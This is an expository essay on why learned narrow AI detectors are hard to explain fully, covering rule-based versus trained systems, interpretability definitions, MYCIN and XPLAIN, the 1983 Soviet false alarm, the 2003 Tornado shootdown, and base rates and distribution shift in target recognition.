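# Explaining narrow statistical AI systems: why full explainability is unlikely and what partial explainability would require

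## Rule-based and learned detection systems

A narrow AI system is built for a single task, such as finding ships in satellite images or estimating whether a loan applicant will repay, unlike the general-purpose models behind chatbots, which take on almost anything a user can type. Explainability is the extent to which a person can give a true and understandable account of why a system produced its output. The explainability of a narrow system depends heavily on which of two main methods engineers use to build it. They can write down the conditions under which a rule-based system should raise an alarm, or they can create a learned (or statistical) system by having a program fit a large set of numbers to examples.

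"Narrow" refers only to a system's task. Mishra and Reiner (2025) count both rule-based and learned approaches as narrow AI in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer on AI in the networks through which leaders control nuclear weapons. A narrow system can also be large, containing millions of numbers even if it has only one job.

Many narrow systems are detectors, which take sensor data as input and report whether a thing of interest is present. A military detector might search satellite radar images for missile launchers, the heavy trucks that carry and fire missiles. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which combines many echoes along the satellite's path into one picture and works at night and through cloud. A medical detector might check chest X-rays for pneumonia, an infection that typically appears as a pale patch where healthy, air-filled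 lung would look dark. Either detector can raise a false alarm or miss a real launcher or case of pneumonia.

### Conditions that people write

Missile early warning gives the plainest case of a rule-based detector, although the target there is a launch in progress and not a parked launcher. Satellites pick up the heat of the rising rocket. Governments keep the actual rules secret, but a schematic version might run like this:

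1. If a spot in the infrared image is brighter than X, mark it.
2. If a marked spot persists over several images and moves, compute its path.
3. If the path fits the climb of a ballistic missile, report "launch".

Each condition refers to heat, persistence or trajectory, which the engineers understood before they wrote any code. A measurable property of the input that a system uses in this way is called a feature. Here people choose the features and write the conditions on them, so when the alarm sounds, the program can list which conditions were met. The drawback is that people have to keep rewriting the rules as new situations turn up, as Vladislav Chernavskikh points out in a background paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024).

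Launchers are harder to detect in radar images, because buildings, fences and rocks also reflect radar strongly. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical solution to a three-stage design that Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre, proposed in 1993. Pre-screening removes the background and keeps small regions that might contain a target. Discrimination separates real targets from natural clutter among those regions. Classification then identifies the type of target, using features that engineers designed, such as the arrangement of the strongest reflecting points or the shape of the outline.

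A common tool for pre-screening is the constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector. It compares each pixel with the average brightness of its surroundings and marks it if it is more than *k* times as bright, where *k* is chosen by the engineer. On idealised uniform ground, where brightness follows an exponential distribution, a background pixel exceeds *k* times the average with probability e^(−*k*). An engineer who will accept one false mark per million pixels solves e^(−*k*) = 10^(−6) and gets *k* ≈ 13.8. An image of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels would still yield about a hundred false marks, and real ground, with its sheds and tree lines, can yield far more, so later stages are needed to filter them out.

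### Numbers fitted to examples

Now suppose that engineers have several thousand small radar images, each with a label: launcher or no launcher. The simplest kind of learned detector still uses features that people chose. Let *x*₁ be the contrast of the bright object with its background and *x*₂ its length in tens of metres. The detector computes

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*)))

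which always lies between 0 and 1. The numbers *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* are the parameters, and nobody writes them in by hand. They can all start at zero, so that every image gets a score of 0.5. The training program then takes one labelled image, computes its score, and changes each *w* by a small step times (label − score) times the matching feature, where the label is 1 for a launcher and 0 otherwise. (For *b* it leaves the feature out.)

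Suppose the image shows a launcher with contrast 3 and length 12 metres, and the step is 0.1. The label exceeds the score by 0.5, so *w*₁ becomes 0.15, *w*₂ becomes 0.06 and *b* becomes 0.05. The same image now scores 0.64. Images without launchers move the parameters the other way. Training repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times, until further repetition barely improves how well the scores separate the two classes on images the engineers held back for testing.

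After that the engineers fix the parameters and run the detector on new images, a step called inference. They also choose a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. A low threshold catches more launchers at the price of more false alarms. (Whether a score of 0.64 means a 64% chance of a launcher is a separate matter, that of calibration.)

Deep learning replaces hand-chosen features with learned ones. The program passes the raw pixels through a neural network, a stack of layers in which each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's results and applies a simple non-linear function to them. Training adjusts the weights in every layer at once. The results in the middle layers serve as features, as contrast and length did above, but no engineer chose or named them.

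The pneumonia detector shows why builders accept this. A rule such as "pale region inside the chest" would also flag the heart and ribs, and a version restricted to the lungs would still flag tumours, collapsed lung and fluid from heart failure. Radiologists can tell these apart with fair success, but they would struggle to write the differences down as conditions on pixels. Labels are much easier to get, because hospitals keep archives of X-rays with the radiologists' readings, so builders collect labels and let training find the numbers. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, points out that this is still a way of programming a computer. It also stresses that the method is fundamentally statistical, so training finds correlations in the examples. If one hospital's portable machine takes most of the pneumonia pictures, the detector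 can learn to treat that machine's marks as a sign of pneumonia.

Rule-based and learned systems can both be deterministic, although the contrast between them is often mistakenly drawn on that basis. Mishra and Reiner describe deterministic systems as those that always give the same output for the same input, and their examples are all hand-programmed. But a neural network with fixed parameters ordinarily fits this description too, since it gives the same X-ray the same score each time, apart from rounding differences. SIPRI notes that some models keep adjusting their parameters in use, and the scores those models give can change. With a learned detector, people lose the ability to work out in advance, from conditions they can read, what it will do with a new image.

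### Where each kind is in use

According to SIPRI, rule-based AI has been part of nuclear command systems since the cold war, and missile early warning relies on it to identify a launch and its trajectory before human operators check the result. Mishra and Reiner say the same, but this adds little confirmation because they cite SIPRI, which in turn cites a 2023 study by the Center for Naval Analyses. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* is consistent with the claim. It reports that most computers in the nuclear enterprise run conventional, hand-written programs, and that nobody outside government knows how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command.

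*Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the US Space Force has retired the last two satellites of its Defense Support Program and is preparing to field a new architecture. New satellites need not use learned detectors, but the Pentagon clearly wants more than fixed rules somewhere in the warning chain. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a solicitation, with bids due on 24 September, for software that would fuse radar, satellite imagery, video and intelligence reports into "confidence-scored alerts" within five seconds. SIPRI reports that some experts expect states to stay with rule-based AI in the nuclear domain because failure there would be so serious.

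Outside that core, learned systems are spreading. SIPRI's examples from 2024 include a tool for detecting underwater threats, which the US Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit built in a year, and work by Australia, Britain and the United States on processing sonar data to track Chinese submarines. They also include Indian research on deep learning for radar and American efforts to track hypersonic missiles. SIPRI warned at the time against calling any of this a fully operational advanced capability.

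That warning is out of date for imagery analysis. Palantir's Maven Smart System identifies vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles from satellite, drone and radar data. It was already the US military's primary AI system in March, during a campaign of thousands of strikes on Iran, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that developers trained its image-recognition models on millions of labelled pictures, that every US combatant command has it, and that it had more than 20,000 active users. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that by September a Pentagon official cited over 100,000 personnel, although the two counts may not measure the same thing.

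A smaller contract may matter as much for explainability. In January 2026, the Pentagon's AI office engaged the company Raft to let operators in the Middle East command train and update image-recognition models without data scientists, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Raft Wins CDAO OTA for AI Mission System*. If that works as the company describes, an account of how a detector behaves could go out of date in days because operators would have updated the model.

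Civilian users work with much the same techniques. Zhou and colleagues list ship detection for traffic management and fishery supervision among the uses of radar target recognition. *Deep learning-based object detection of offshore platforms on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (Spanier, Hoeser and Kuenzer, 2025) applies deep learning to images from a European radar satellite. This is technically close to searching for launchers, although platforms are larger and stay in place. Hospitals use rule-based alerts, such as a warning when a prescription exceeds the maximum dose, alongside learned systems that read scans. Lenders may have a written rule to refuse anyone with an open bankruptcy, and also use credit scores whose weights usually come from past borrowers' repayment records.

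### Why the line is not sharp

The CFAR detector above falls between the two kinds. People wrote the condition, but the number in it comes from a statistical model of the background, and the program estimates the local average separately for every pixel. Engineers set many thresholds in rule-based systems in a similar way, by trying several values on recorded data and keeping the one that gives the best results, which is in effect training with one parameter instead of millions.

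An expert can write a decision tree, or a program can learn one from data. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a verdict, for instance "more than two missed payments?", then "income below 20,000?", then "refuse". Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, recall that the military decision-support systems of the 1970s relied on intricate decision trees, into which developers gradually embedded more expert knowledge. A program can instead build a tree from past loans. It tries many possible questions and cut-off values, keeps whichever best separates the people who repaid from those who did not, and then does the same within each branch. Either way, the finished tree looks like a set of rules and a reader can follow it, but someone had a reason for putting the cut-off at 20,000 only if an expert wrote the tree.

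Fielded systems often combine rules with learned models. According to Wood and colleagues, who draw on the company's own claims, Palantir's MetaConstellation uses learned models to find objects in images and then notifies an operator when conditions set by the user are met. For example, a rule might be "tell me if a launcher appears within 50 kilometres of this border". The rule is readable, but the term "a launcher" stands for the output of a neural network. Older military models also mix methods. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes narrow models based on physics, such as those for air-to-air engagements, from campaign models that rely on statistical inference or combine the two. Zhou and colleagues argue that researchers in radar recognition have built CFAR and the physics of scattering into modern deep learning instead of discarding them.

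So it makes more sense to ask of each part of a system, rather than of the whole, whether a person wrote it or training produced it, and whether anyone can read it.

Wood and colleagues similarly find, in a survey of military systems from facial recognition to maintenance planning, that an objection to one type often does not apply to another. Bias related to how people look is a serious worry for facial recognition but has little bearing on software that transcribes intercepted radio speech, where unfamiliar dialects are more likely to cause errors. SIPRI overlooks such differences when it uses "hallucination" both for a language model that invents facts and for a vision model that misidentifies an object. The vision model's error is an ordinary false alarm, which testers can count by running the model on images whose contents they know.

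Wood and colleagues question the training of a South Korean anti-tank missile because the 800,000-plus frames its makers advertise would come to under ten hours of film at cinema speed. This criticism seems weak. Wood and colleagues themselves allow that the developers probably chose the stills with care, and 800,000 varied images would be a respectable collection (ImageNet, the standard research set for image recognition, has about 1.3 million in its best-known version). It would be more useful to ask how varied the frames are. The criticism also applies only to learned detectors, because a hand-written rule has no training set.

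Some objections apply to both detectors because they share the feature being criticized. If millions of fitted parameters make a detector hard to explain, that is true of both the launcher detector and the pneumonia detector, regardless of who owns them. An objection about labels would apply differently to the two, because doctors can often check a doubtful X-ray against laboratory tests or the patient's later course, whereas an analyst who labels a blurred shape in a foreign forest as a launcher may never find out whether it was one.

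## What a full explanation would be, and how close rule-based systems come

People use "explainable" in several senses, so the claim that nobody can explain a learned detector means little until the speaker picks one. The strictest useful sense is a full explanation, meaning a complete account that is true of the system on every input and that a person can understand.

Truth and completeness can be defined precisely. Let *f*(*x*) be the system's output for input *x*, and let *E*(*x*) be the set of outputs that the explanation leaves possible for *x*. The explanation is true if *f*(*x*) belongs to *E*(*x*) for every *x*. It is complete if *E*(*x*) never has more than one member. "The detector reports a launcher only if the image contains something bright" may well be true, but it is far from complete, because many images that contain something bright produce no report. Graspability has no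 such formula, but a workable test is whether a trained person, given the explanation and an input, could work out the output in reasonable time without running the system.

The CFAR detector's single brightness rule, with the value of *k* and a note of which neighbouring pixels count as surroundings, fully explains that stage of a radar system. The definition of a full explanation can therefore be met.

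This definition is lenient in that it concerns only outputs, so an account of a different procedure that always gave the same result would pass. Many researchers also want the account to follow the steps the system actually takes. That would make a full explanation harder to get, so any argument that learned detectors fail the looser definition also applies to the stricter one. The two definitions also differ much less if "every input" is taken literally. Suppose the pneumonia detector has come to rely on the portable machine's marks, while its makers explain it as responding to pale patches in the lung. Their explanation may fit every image in the hospital's archive, but "every input" also includes a picture of a healthy lung with the machine's marks pasted in, which the explanation will not fit.

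### Transparency, traceability, predictability and plausibility

Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that machine-learning papers called models interpretable without a shared definition of the word. He separated transparency, which is some understanding of how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a model that may stay opaque.

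In "The Mythos of Model Interpretability", Zachary Lipton describes three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can use the input and parameters to work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, such as a decision tree question that reads "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency means understanding the training method, for example by proving that training will always settle on the same solution.

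Simulatability comes closest to full explanation, and a model can have the other kinds of transparency without it. A credit score that adds up 10,000 clearly named features is decomposable, but no loan officer could hold it in mind. The weights on clearly named features can also mislead. In Lipton's example of a flu-risk model, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, so someone who sees only a positive weight could wrongly conclude that vaccines cause flu.

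A system is traceable if someone can reconstruct afterwards which input, software version and steps led to a given output. This is mostly a matter of keeping records. A neural network can be fully traceable in this sense, because engineers can store the input image, the parameters and every intermediate result, and replay the whole computation. But the resulting log contains millions of numbers that no one can interpret.

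A system is predictable if people can foresee what it will do, whether or not they know why. An analyst who has worked with a launcher detector for a year may know that it also flags fuel trucks, and may predict its output correctly nearly every time. A full explanation would also make the system predictable, at least for inputs one can specify, but experience can do so without any explanation.

Plausibility is the easiest of these to mistake for explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define it as how convincing an interpretation is to people, and contrast it with faithfulness, how accurately the interpretation reflects the model's actual reasoning. They worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing account of it, will assume the account describes how the model reached the prediction. They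 suggest that an account that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst case. A related paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

### A list of parameters and a persuasive heat map

Suppose the maker of an image-recognition network publishes every parameter and a diagram of how the layers connect. This description is true and complete, since anyone could use it to compute the output for any image. But ResNet-50, a widely used network of moderate size, has about 25 million parameters and performs roughly 4 billion multiplications per image. A person doing one multiplication a second without stopping would need more than 120 years to compute one output.

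"Reasonable time" could mean a minute or a month. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but he points out that human limits confine the dispute to a few orders of magnitude, and 120 years is outside that range. The list might have a much shorter equivalent that a person could grasp. Whether one exists for a large learned system depends on the length of the shortest true account of that system, which we can't determine from the list itself.

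The opposite failure is an explanation that anyone can follow but that is false. A heat map colours the parts of an input according to how much each supposedly contributed to the output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heat maps highlight random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon find the sensible-looking maps reassuring and the odd ones suspicious. They would make better decisions with the maps than without them, even though the maps would have nothing to do with how the system reached its outputs.

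The case is contrived, because a program with such reliable information about its own errors could correct them, but a weaker version is realistic. Any correlation between how sensible the maps look and how often the system is right will improve users' results, whether or not the maps are true. For a launcher detector, a map that always highlighted the most vehicle-like object in the image would please analysts even if the detector had responded to tyre tracks.

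So users' better performance with an explanation is not evidence that it is true, and neither is their opinion of it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Researchers can instead test a map against the system. One test that Jacovi and Goldberg describe is to erase the parts of the input that the map ranks highest and see whether the output changes. They expect most explanation methods to fail such tests in some cases, so they propose judging how faithful a method is for particular tasks and kinds of input, rather than whether it is faithful.

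### MYCIN and its rule traces

A rule trace looks like a much better explanation than a parameter list or a heat map. The classic example comes from MYCIN, a program that Stanford University researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on which bacteria were probably causing a serious infection and which drugs to give. One of its several hundred rules was roughly this: if the organism is gram-positive (a result of a standard staining test), is round, and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

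The 0.7 is a certainty factor, the experts' estimate of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. MYCIN multiplied it by the certainty of the weakest condition. If the doctor was sure of the stain and the shape but only 0.8 sure of the chains, the rule contributed 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. A second rule contributing 0.3 to the same conclusion would then close 30% of the remaining gap to 1, giving 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.44 ≈ 0.69.

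MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules with conclusions about identity. For each condition in those rules, it looked for other rules that could establish it, or asked the doctor. A doctor who wanted to know the reason for a question could type WHY, and MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to apply and the conditions it had already established. Typing WHY again displayed the rule that needed this rule's conclusion. Typing HOW displayed the rules the program had used to reach a conclusion.

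*Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) recommends explanation facilities, arguing that experts and laypeople are more likely to accept a program that can explain itself. A merely plausible explanation would serve that purpose too. MYCIN's answers differ from the imaginary heat maps because the program translated into English the same rules it was executing, which left little room for the answers to be false.

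For a single diagnosis, then, the trace was true, close to complete, and readable by a doctor. At first, the explanation program could not explain a particular prescription as it could a diagnosis, because the programmers had written the drug-selection step as ordinary code instead of rules. William Clancey, a member of the project, later took on rewriting that step.

A trace also covers only one consultation. Explaining MYCIN as a whole would require presenting all its rules, and nobody can hold in mind several hundred rules that feed certainty factors into one another, even if each is clear by itself. Lipton argues more generally that rule lists, decision trees and linear models are not inherently interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. In a decision tree twenty questions deep, a reader can follow any one verdict in at most twenty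 steps, but the full tree can have over a million endings.

### Rules that omit their own reasons

Clancey found a different problem soon after he joined the project in January 1975. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), he recalls writing an essay that April on why one simple rule was so hard to understand. The rule barred the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under seven. If a doctor typed WHY, the system could show only the rule itself.

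The rule against giving tetracycline to patients under seven omits its reason, which is that the drug binds to calcium in growing teeth and bones and can stain the teeth permanently. It also omits the judgement that stained teeth are bad enough to choose another drug when another will do. A doctor who knows this also knows when to break the rule, which no one could work out from the words "if the patient is under seven" alone. For example, doctors now give doxycycline, a related drug, to young children with suspected Rocky Mountain spotted fever, because the disease can kill within days and the drug works.

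Clancey developed the point in a 1983 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, separating three kinds of knowledge that MYCIN's developers had used without recording: the facts that support a rule, the structure of the medical field, and the strategy for working through a case. Some of this knowledge was hidden in the order of a rule's conditions. One rule about meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, checks whether the patient is over 17 and then whether the patient is an alcoholic. The age condition mainly stops the program from asking whether a small child drinks. A trace prints both conditions in the same form, so a reader could easily mistake the age condition for medical evidence.

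William Swartout was working on the same gap at MIT, apparently in parallel, since his thesis, *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), came out two years before Clancey's article. He observes that the usual methods translate a program's code, or a record of its execution, into English. The result can adequately describe what the program did, but it can't explain why that was reasonable unless the programmer has typed in the reasons as ready-made text. The programmer needs those reasons to write the program, but the finished code doesn't contain them.

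Swartout's remedy, described in *XPLAIN* (1983), was to have a program write the code and record how it did so. The system starts with a model of the medical facts, for instance that low potassium and the heart drug digitalis both make the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms. It also has general principles, such as lowering the dose when the patient already has a condition that adds to the drug's danger. An automatic programmer works step by step from an abstract goal to finished code and stores each step. When a user asks why the program needs the potassium level, XPLAIN finds the answer in the stored steps: low potassium and digitalis pose the same danger to the heart, so the program will reduce the dose if potassium is low.

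Swartout used the method to rebuild major parts of an existing adviser on digitalis doses, and judged the new explanations superior. He was assessing his own design, but the explanations do seem to improve on a bare trace. Someone still has to supply the facts and principles, and XPLAIN has no recorded reasons for those, so it can justify more than MYCIN could but cannot justify what it was given. The method also requires that somebody knew the reasons before the program existed. For a detector trained on labelled images, there is no such knowledge to record, only the examples and a procedure for reducing errors on them.

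A full explanation should arguably also have to include reasons of this kind. A person who asks why a program refused a drug or a loan usually wants to know whether the refusal makes sense. Lipton notes that explanations meant to let people contest a decision must offer reasoning they can dispute.

But under this requirement, no wrong output could have a full explanation, because there is no good reason for it, and wrong outputs such as false alarms are the ones investigators most want to understand. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Camburu's definition of a faithful explanation as one that describes the model's decision process, whether or not that process is a correct argument about the task. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise insist that researchers should be able to interpret a model's mistakes just as well as its successes. Conversely, *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial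 Intelligence Models* (2019) reports the view that a system can justify its outputs without showing users any of its internal workings, much as people do.

Including justification in the definition would also make the case against learned systems too easy, since most rule-based systems would fail the same test. It is better to ask for justification separately. This fits Clancey's later view. Clancey writes that in the 1970s, researchers on the project saw the reason behind a rule as objective proof that the rule was correct. By 1993 he saw it as a record of why someone wrote the rule, useful to whoever has to interpret or improve the rule later.

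### The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983

Two military accidents show how much a true trace helps when the output is wrong. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites received an alarm for one missile launch from the United States, then several more. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reports that a computer algorithm had generated the alarm from satellite data. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. They could also look at the sensor picture directly, and it did not confirm a launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reported the alarm as false.

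Chatham House, a policy institute in London, gives a different account of the visual check, saying that poor weather made it impossible. It also reports that the console showed a reliability rating of 3, the highest, which made Petrov more suspicious because the system should not have been able to give that rating in those conditions.

No official inquiry report is public. A high-level commission investigated for the defence minister and, according to a Soviet general's recollections cited by Podvig, found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs what that lighting may have been. The satellite watched the American missile fields at a grazing angle, close to the edge of the Earth's disc. At this angle, a rising rocket stands out against black space, and the long path through the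 atmosphere absorbs most of the sunlight reflected by clouds and ground. But at the moment of the alarm, the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun lay on one line. High clouds, above most of the absorbing air, could have reflected the sun into the sensor like mirrors. The three researchers present this as a guess because they infer the clouds from the geometry.

If the guess is right, the crew could find no fault and the commission could still criticize the software, because the program probably ran exactly as written. Nobody has published its conditions, but they must have included something about brightness, and brightness indicates a rocket only if nothing else at that angle can shine so strongly in the infrared. The designers had chosen the grazing view to make that assumption true. The assumption was a reason behind the rule, like the harm to children's teeth, so a trace of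 the rule would not have contained it.

Petrov also had reasons from outside the program to doubt the alarm. He did not believe the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew the system was new and unreliable. The popular story that he alone prevented a war is probably exaggerated. Podvig thinks higher command would likely have recognised the alarm as false anyway, and that the most serious step it could have taken was to issue a preliminary command, which lets launch orders through but does not launch anything.

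Once engineers suspected reflections, they could make specific repairs. According to Forden and colleagues, the Soviet Union apparently began the next year to keep a backup satellite over the eastern Atlantic, so that at least one of two very different viewing angles would always be free of glare. Later changes to hardware and software filtered out such events. Stored data may have helped as much as readable code, because investigators who can read a rule but have no record of the input can only guess at what triggered it. The Soviet satellites sent essentially all their raw data to the ground, which gave engineers a detailed record of the natural background, while American satellites did much of the processing on board and sent down about 0.5 percent of their data.

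### The Tornado over Kuwait

On the night of 22 March 2003 (23 March in Kuwait), an American battery of Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, a two-seat combat aircraft, as it descended towards its base after a mission over Iraq. Both crew members were killed. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the official summary of Britain's inquiry, reports that the radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at the battery. The system sent the aircraft an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

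In outline, the Patriot classified a track as an anti-radiation missile if it had the flight profile of one and did not identify itself as friendly. The Tornado met both conditions. The programmed profile was very broad because it was based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and it included a Tornado beginning its descent. The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, that its crew did not know about. The classifier therefore applied its criteria correctly, but those criteria should not have covered this aircraft.

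With such a rule, changing either condition would have prevented the error, and the trace doesn't show which one was at fault. The American and British accounts differ on this point. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports that American officials attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's IFF. The British board counted that failure as a contributory factor, but also held that the criteria should have been much tighter and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. Caplin (2004), the minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. Choosing between the two conditions requires asking what each was for, which is a question of justification.

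Much of the inquiry dealt with problems outside the classifier. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace. The battery had also not received the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, but the training had not focused on spotting false alarms. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

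In line with the findings, British commanders called for a check of every aircraft's IFF after take-off and a cockpit warning that would cover every way the equipment could fail. The criteria belonged to the US Army, and the summary records no change to them, only a recommendation that British liaison officers follow up on American action. Still, the board could identify the condition that was too broad and describe a better one.

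If a neural network had classified the track, investigators could have replayed the error from the stored radar data, but they would not have found a rule to tighten. The engineers would have had to add examples of descending aircraft, retrain the network, and test it for new errors. Tightening a written rule is also risky, because a real missile might fall outside the narrower profile, but engineers can compare the old and new conditions before making the change to work out which tracks will be classified differently.

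## The uncertainty in a learned detector's output

The Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen, with no indication of how likely it was to be wrong. A learned classifier would also have produced a score, but a score of 0.95 usually doesn't mean that the alarm has a 95% chance of being right.

*The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) describes a trained classifier as a function that computes p(*y*|*x*), the probability of label *y* given input *x*. Training aims at this probability as it holds in the training collection. Engineers building a launcher detector might well include launchers in half of the training images, since a realistic collection would contain hardly any. A score of 0.95 can be accurate for that collection, in that 95% of the images with that score show launchers. In a real landscape, where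 launchers are rare, the percentage would be much lower.

### How many alarms are correct

Suppose a satellite photographs 1,000,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers. A detector finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other objects. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct, even though the detector classifies about 99% of all the objects correctly.

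Bayes' rule gives the general form. With *L* for "the object is a launcher" and *A* for "the detector raises an alarm":

P(*L*|*A*) = P(*A*|*L*) P(*L*) / [P(*A*|*L*) P(*L*) + P(*A*|not *L*) P(not *L*)]

= (0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0094

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before the alarm, the odds that an object is a launcher are 1 to 9,999 (the base rate). An alarm is 95 times as likely for a launcher as for anything else, so the odds rise to 95 to 9,999. The alarm is strong evidence, but launchers are so rare that the object is still probably not one.

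The same step corrects the score of 0.95. In a collection that is half launchers, 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. In the field, those odds become 19 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.2%. The correction works only if launchers and other objects each look the same in the field as they did in the collection.

Engineers can improve the ratio by raising the threshold, but the detector then misses more launchers. In the figures below, the second row repeats the example above and the rest are invented, but any detector that separates the two classes imperfectly has this kind of tradeoff.

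| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99 | 1 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Low | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| High | 80 | 20 | 500 | 14% |
| Very high | 50 | 50 | 10 | 83% |

The best row depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If *p* is the true probability of a launcher, acting on an alarm is worthwhile when *p* times the harm from a miss exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm from a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the break-even point is *p* = 1%. An alarm that is probably false can therefore still justify a second satellite pass, since a false alarm would do little harm there, but it could hardly justify a strike.

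Detectors of medical findings also raise many false alarms, even though such findings are much more common than launchers. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at that hospital as well as at Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false, depending on the network and the site.

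The chance of an error also rises with the number of predictions a system makes per item. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection system that is right on 95% of image patches but needs 30 patches to cover one item. The chance of at least one error per item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. This assumes that the errors are independent, which is probably untrue for neighbouring patches of one object, but checking more patches should still raise the chance of an error.

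Bayes' rule applies to a rule-based alarm just as it does to a learned one.

### Noise, too few examples, and distribution shift

An output can be doubtful for at least three reasons, and they need different remedies.

Sometimes the input doesn't contain enough information to identify an object. A launcher and a fuel truck, each under a net, may send back the same echo, and then no detector could tell them apart from that image. Because this uncertainty comes from the image itself, more training images don't help, but a sharper sensor or a second look might.

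A detector's output is sometimes uncertain because the training data held too few cases like the input to determine the detector's parameters. Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate this with a curve fitted to eleven slightly inaccurate points from a parabola. The curve stays close to the parabola where the points are dense but can deviate far from it in a wide gap between two points. It still returns a value in the gap, just as it does elsewhere.

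In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) used two collections of radar images of ships in which both problems occur. One has a resolution of about 20 metres, so a small fishing boat may cover a single pixel, and it contains only 139 tankers among more than 7,000 ships. The other has a resolution of about 1.5 metres and contains 785 tankers. The best of six models reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats) of 53.2% on the coarse collection and 73.4% on the fine one. Noise and scarcity probably both contribute to the gap, but we can't tell from the totals how much is due to each.

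The remaining source of doubt is distribution shift, where the data in use differ from the training data. Awais and colleagues trained the same models on one collection and tested them on the other. One model had an accuracy of 64.5% only because it labelled nearly every ship as cargo, and 64.5% of the ships in the test collection were cargo ships. It recognised none of the tankers or fishing boats, and its balanced accuracy was 33.3%, the same as guessing.

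The drop is larger for vehicles on land. MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles, has been the standard test of radar vehicle recognition for about 25 years, and modern networks score around 99% on it. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a larger collection of the same name, with 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of terrain, and argues that results under MSTAR's ideal conditions cannot show that the recognition problem is solved. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network on the new collection's two simple terrains. It correctly identified 96.8% of held-out images from those terrains, but 22.8% of images from factory, urban and woodland scenes.

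Shaya traced part of the loss to the ground around the vehicles. A network trained and tested on MSTAR images with the vehicle blanked out identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. This result alone shows only that the background contains information about which vehicle was there, not that a network given the whole image uses it. But on the new terrains, a network trained on the vehicle alone did better than one trained on the whole image (30.8% against 22.8%), so the whole-image network apparently relied on the background.

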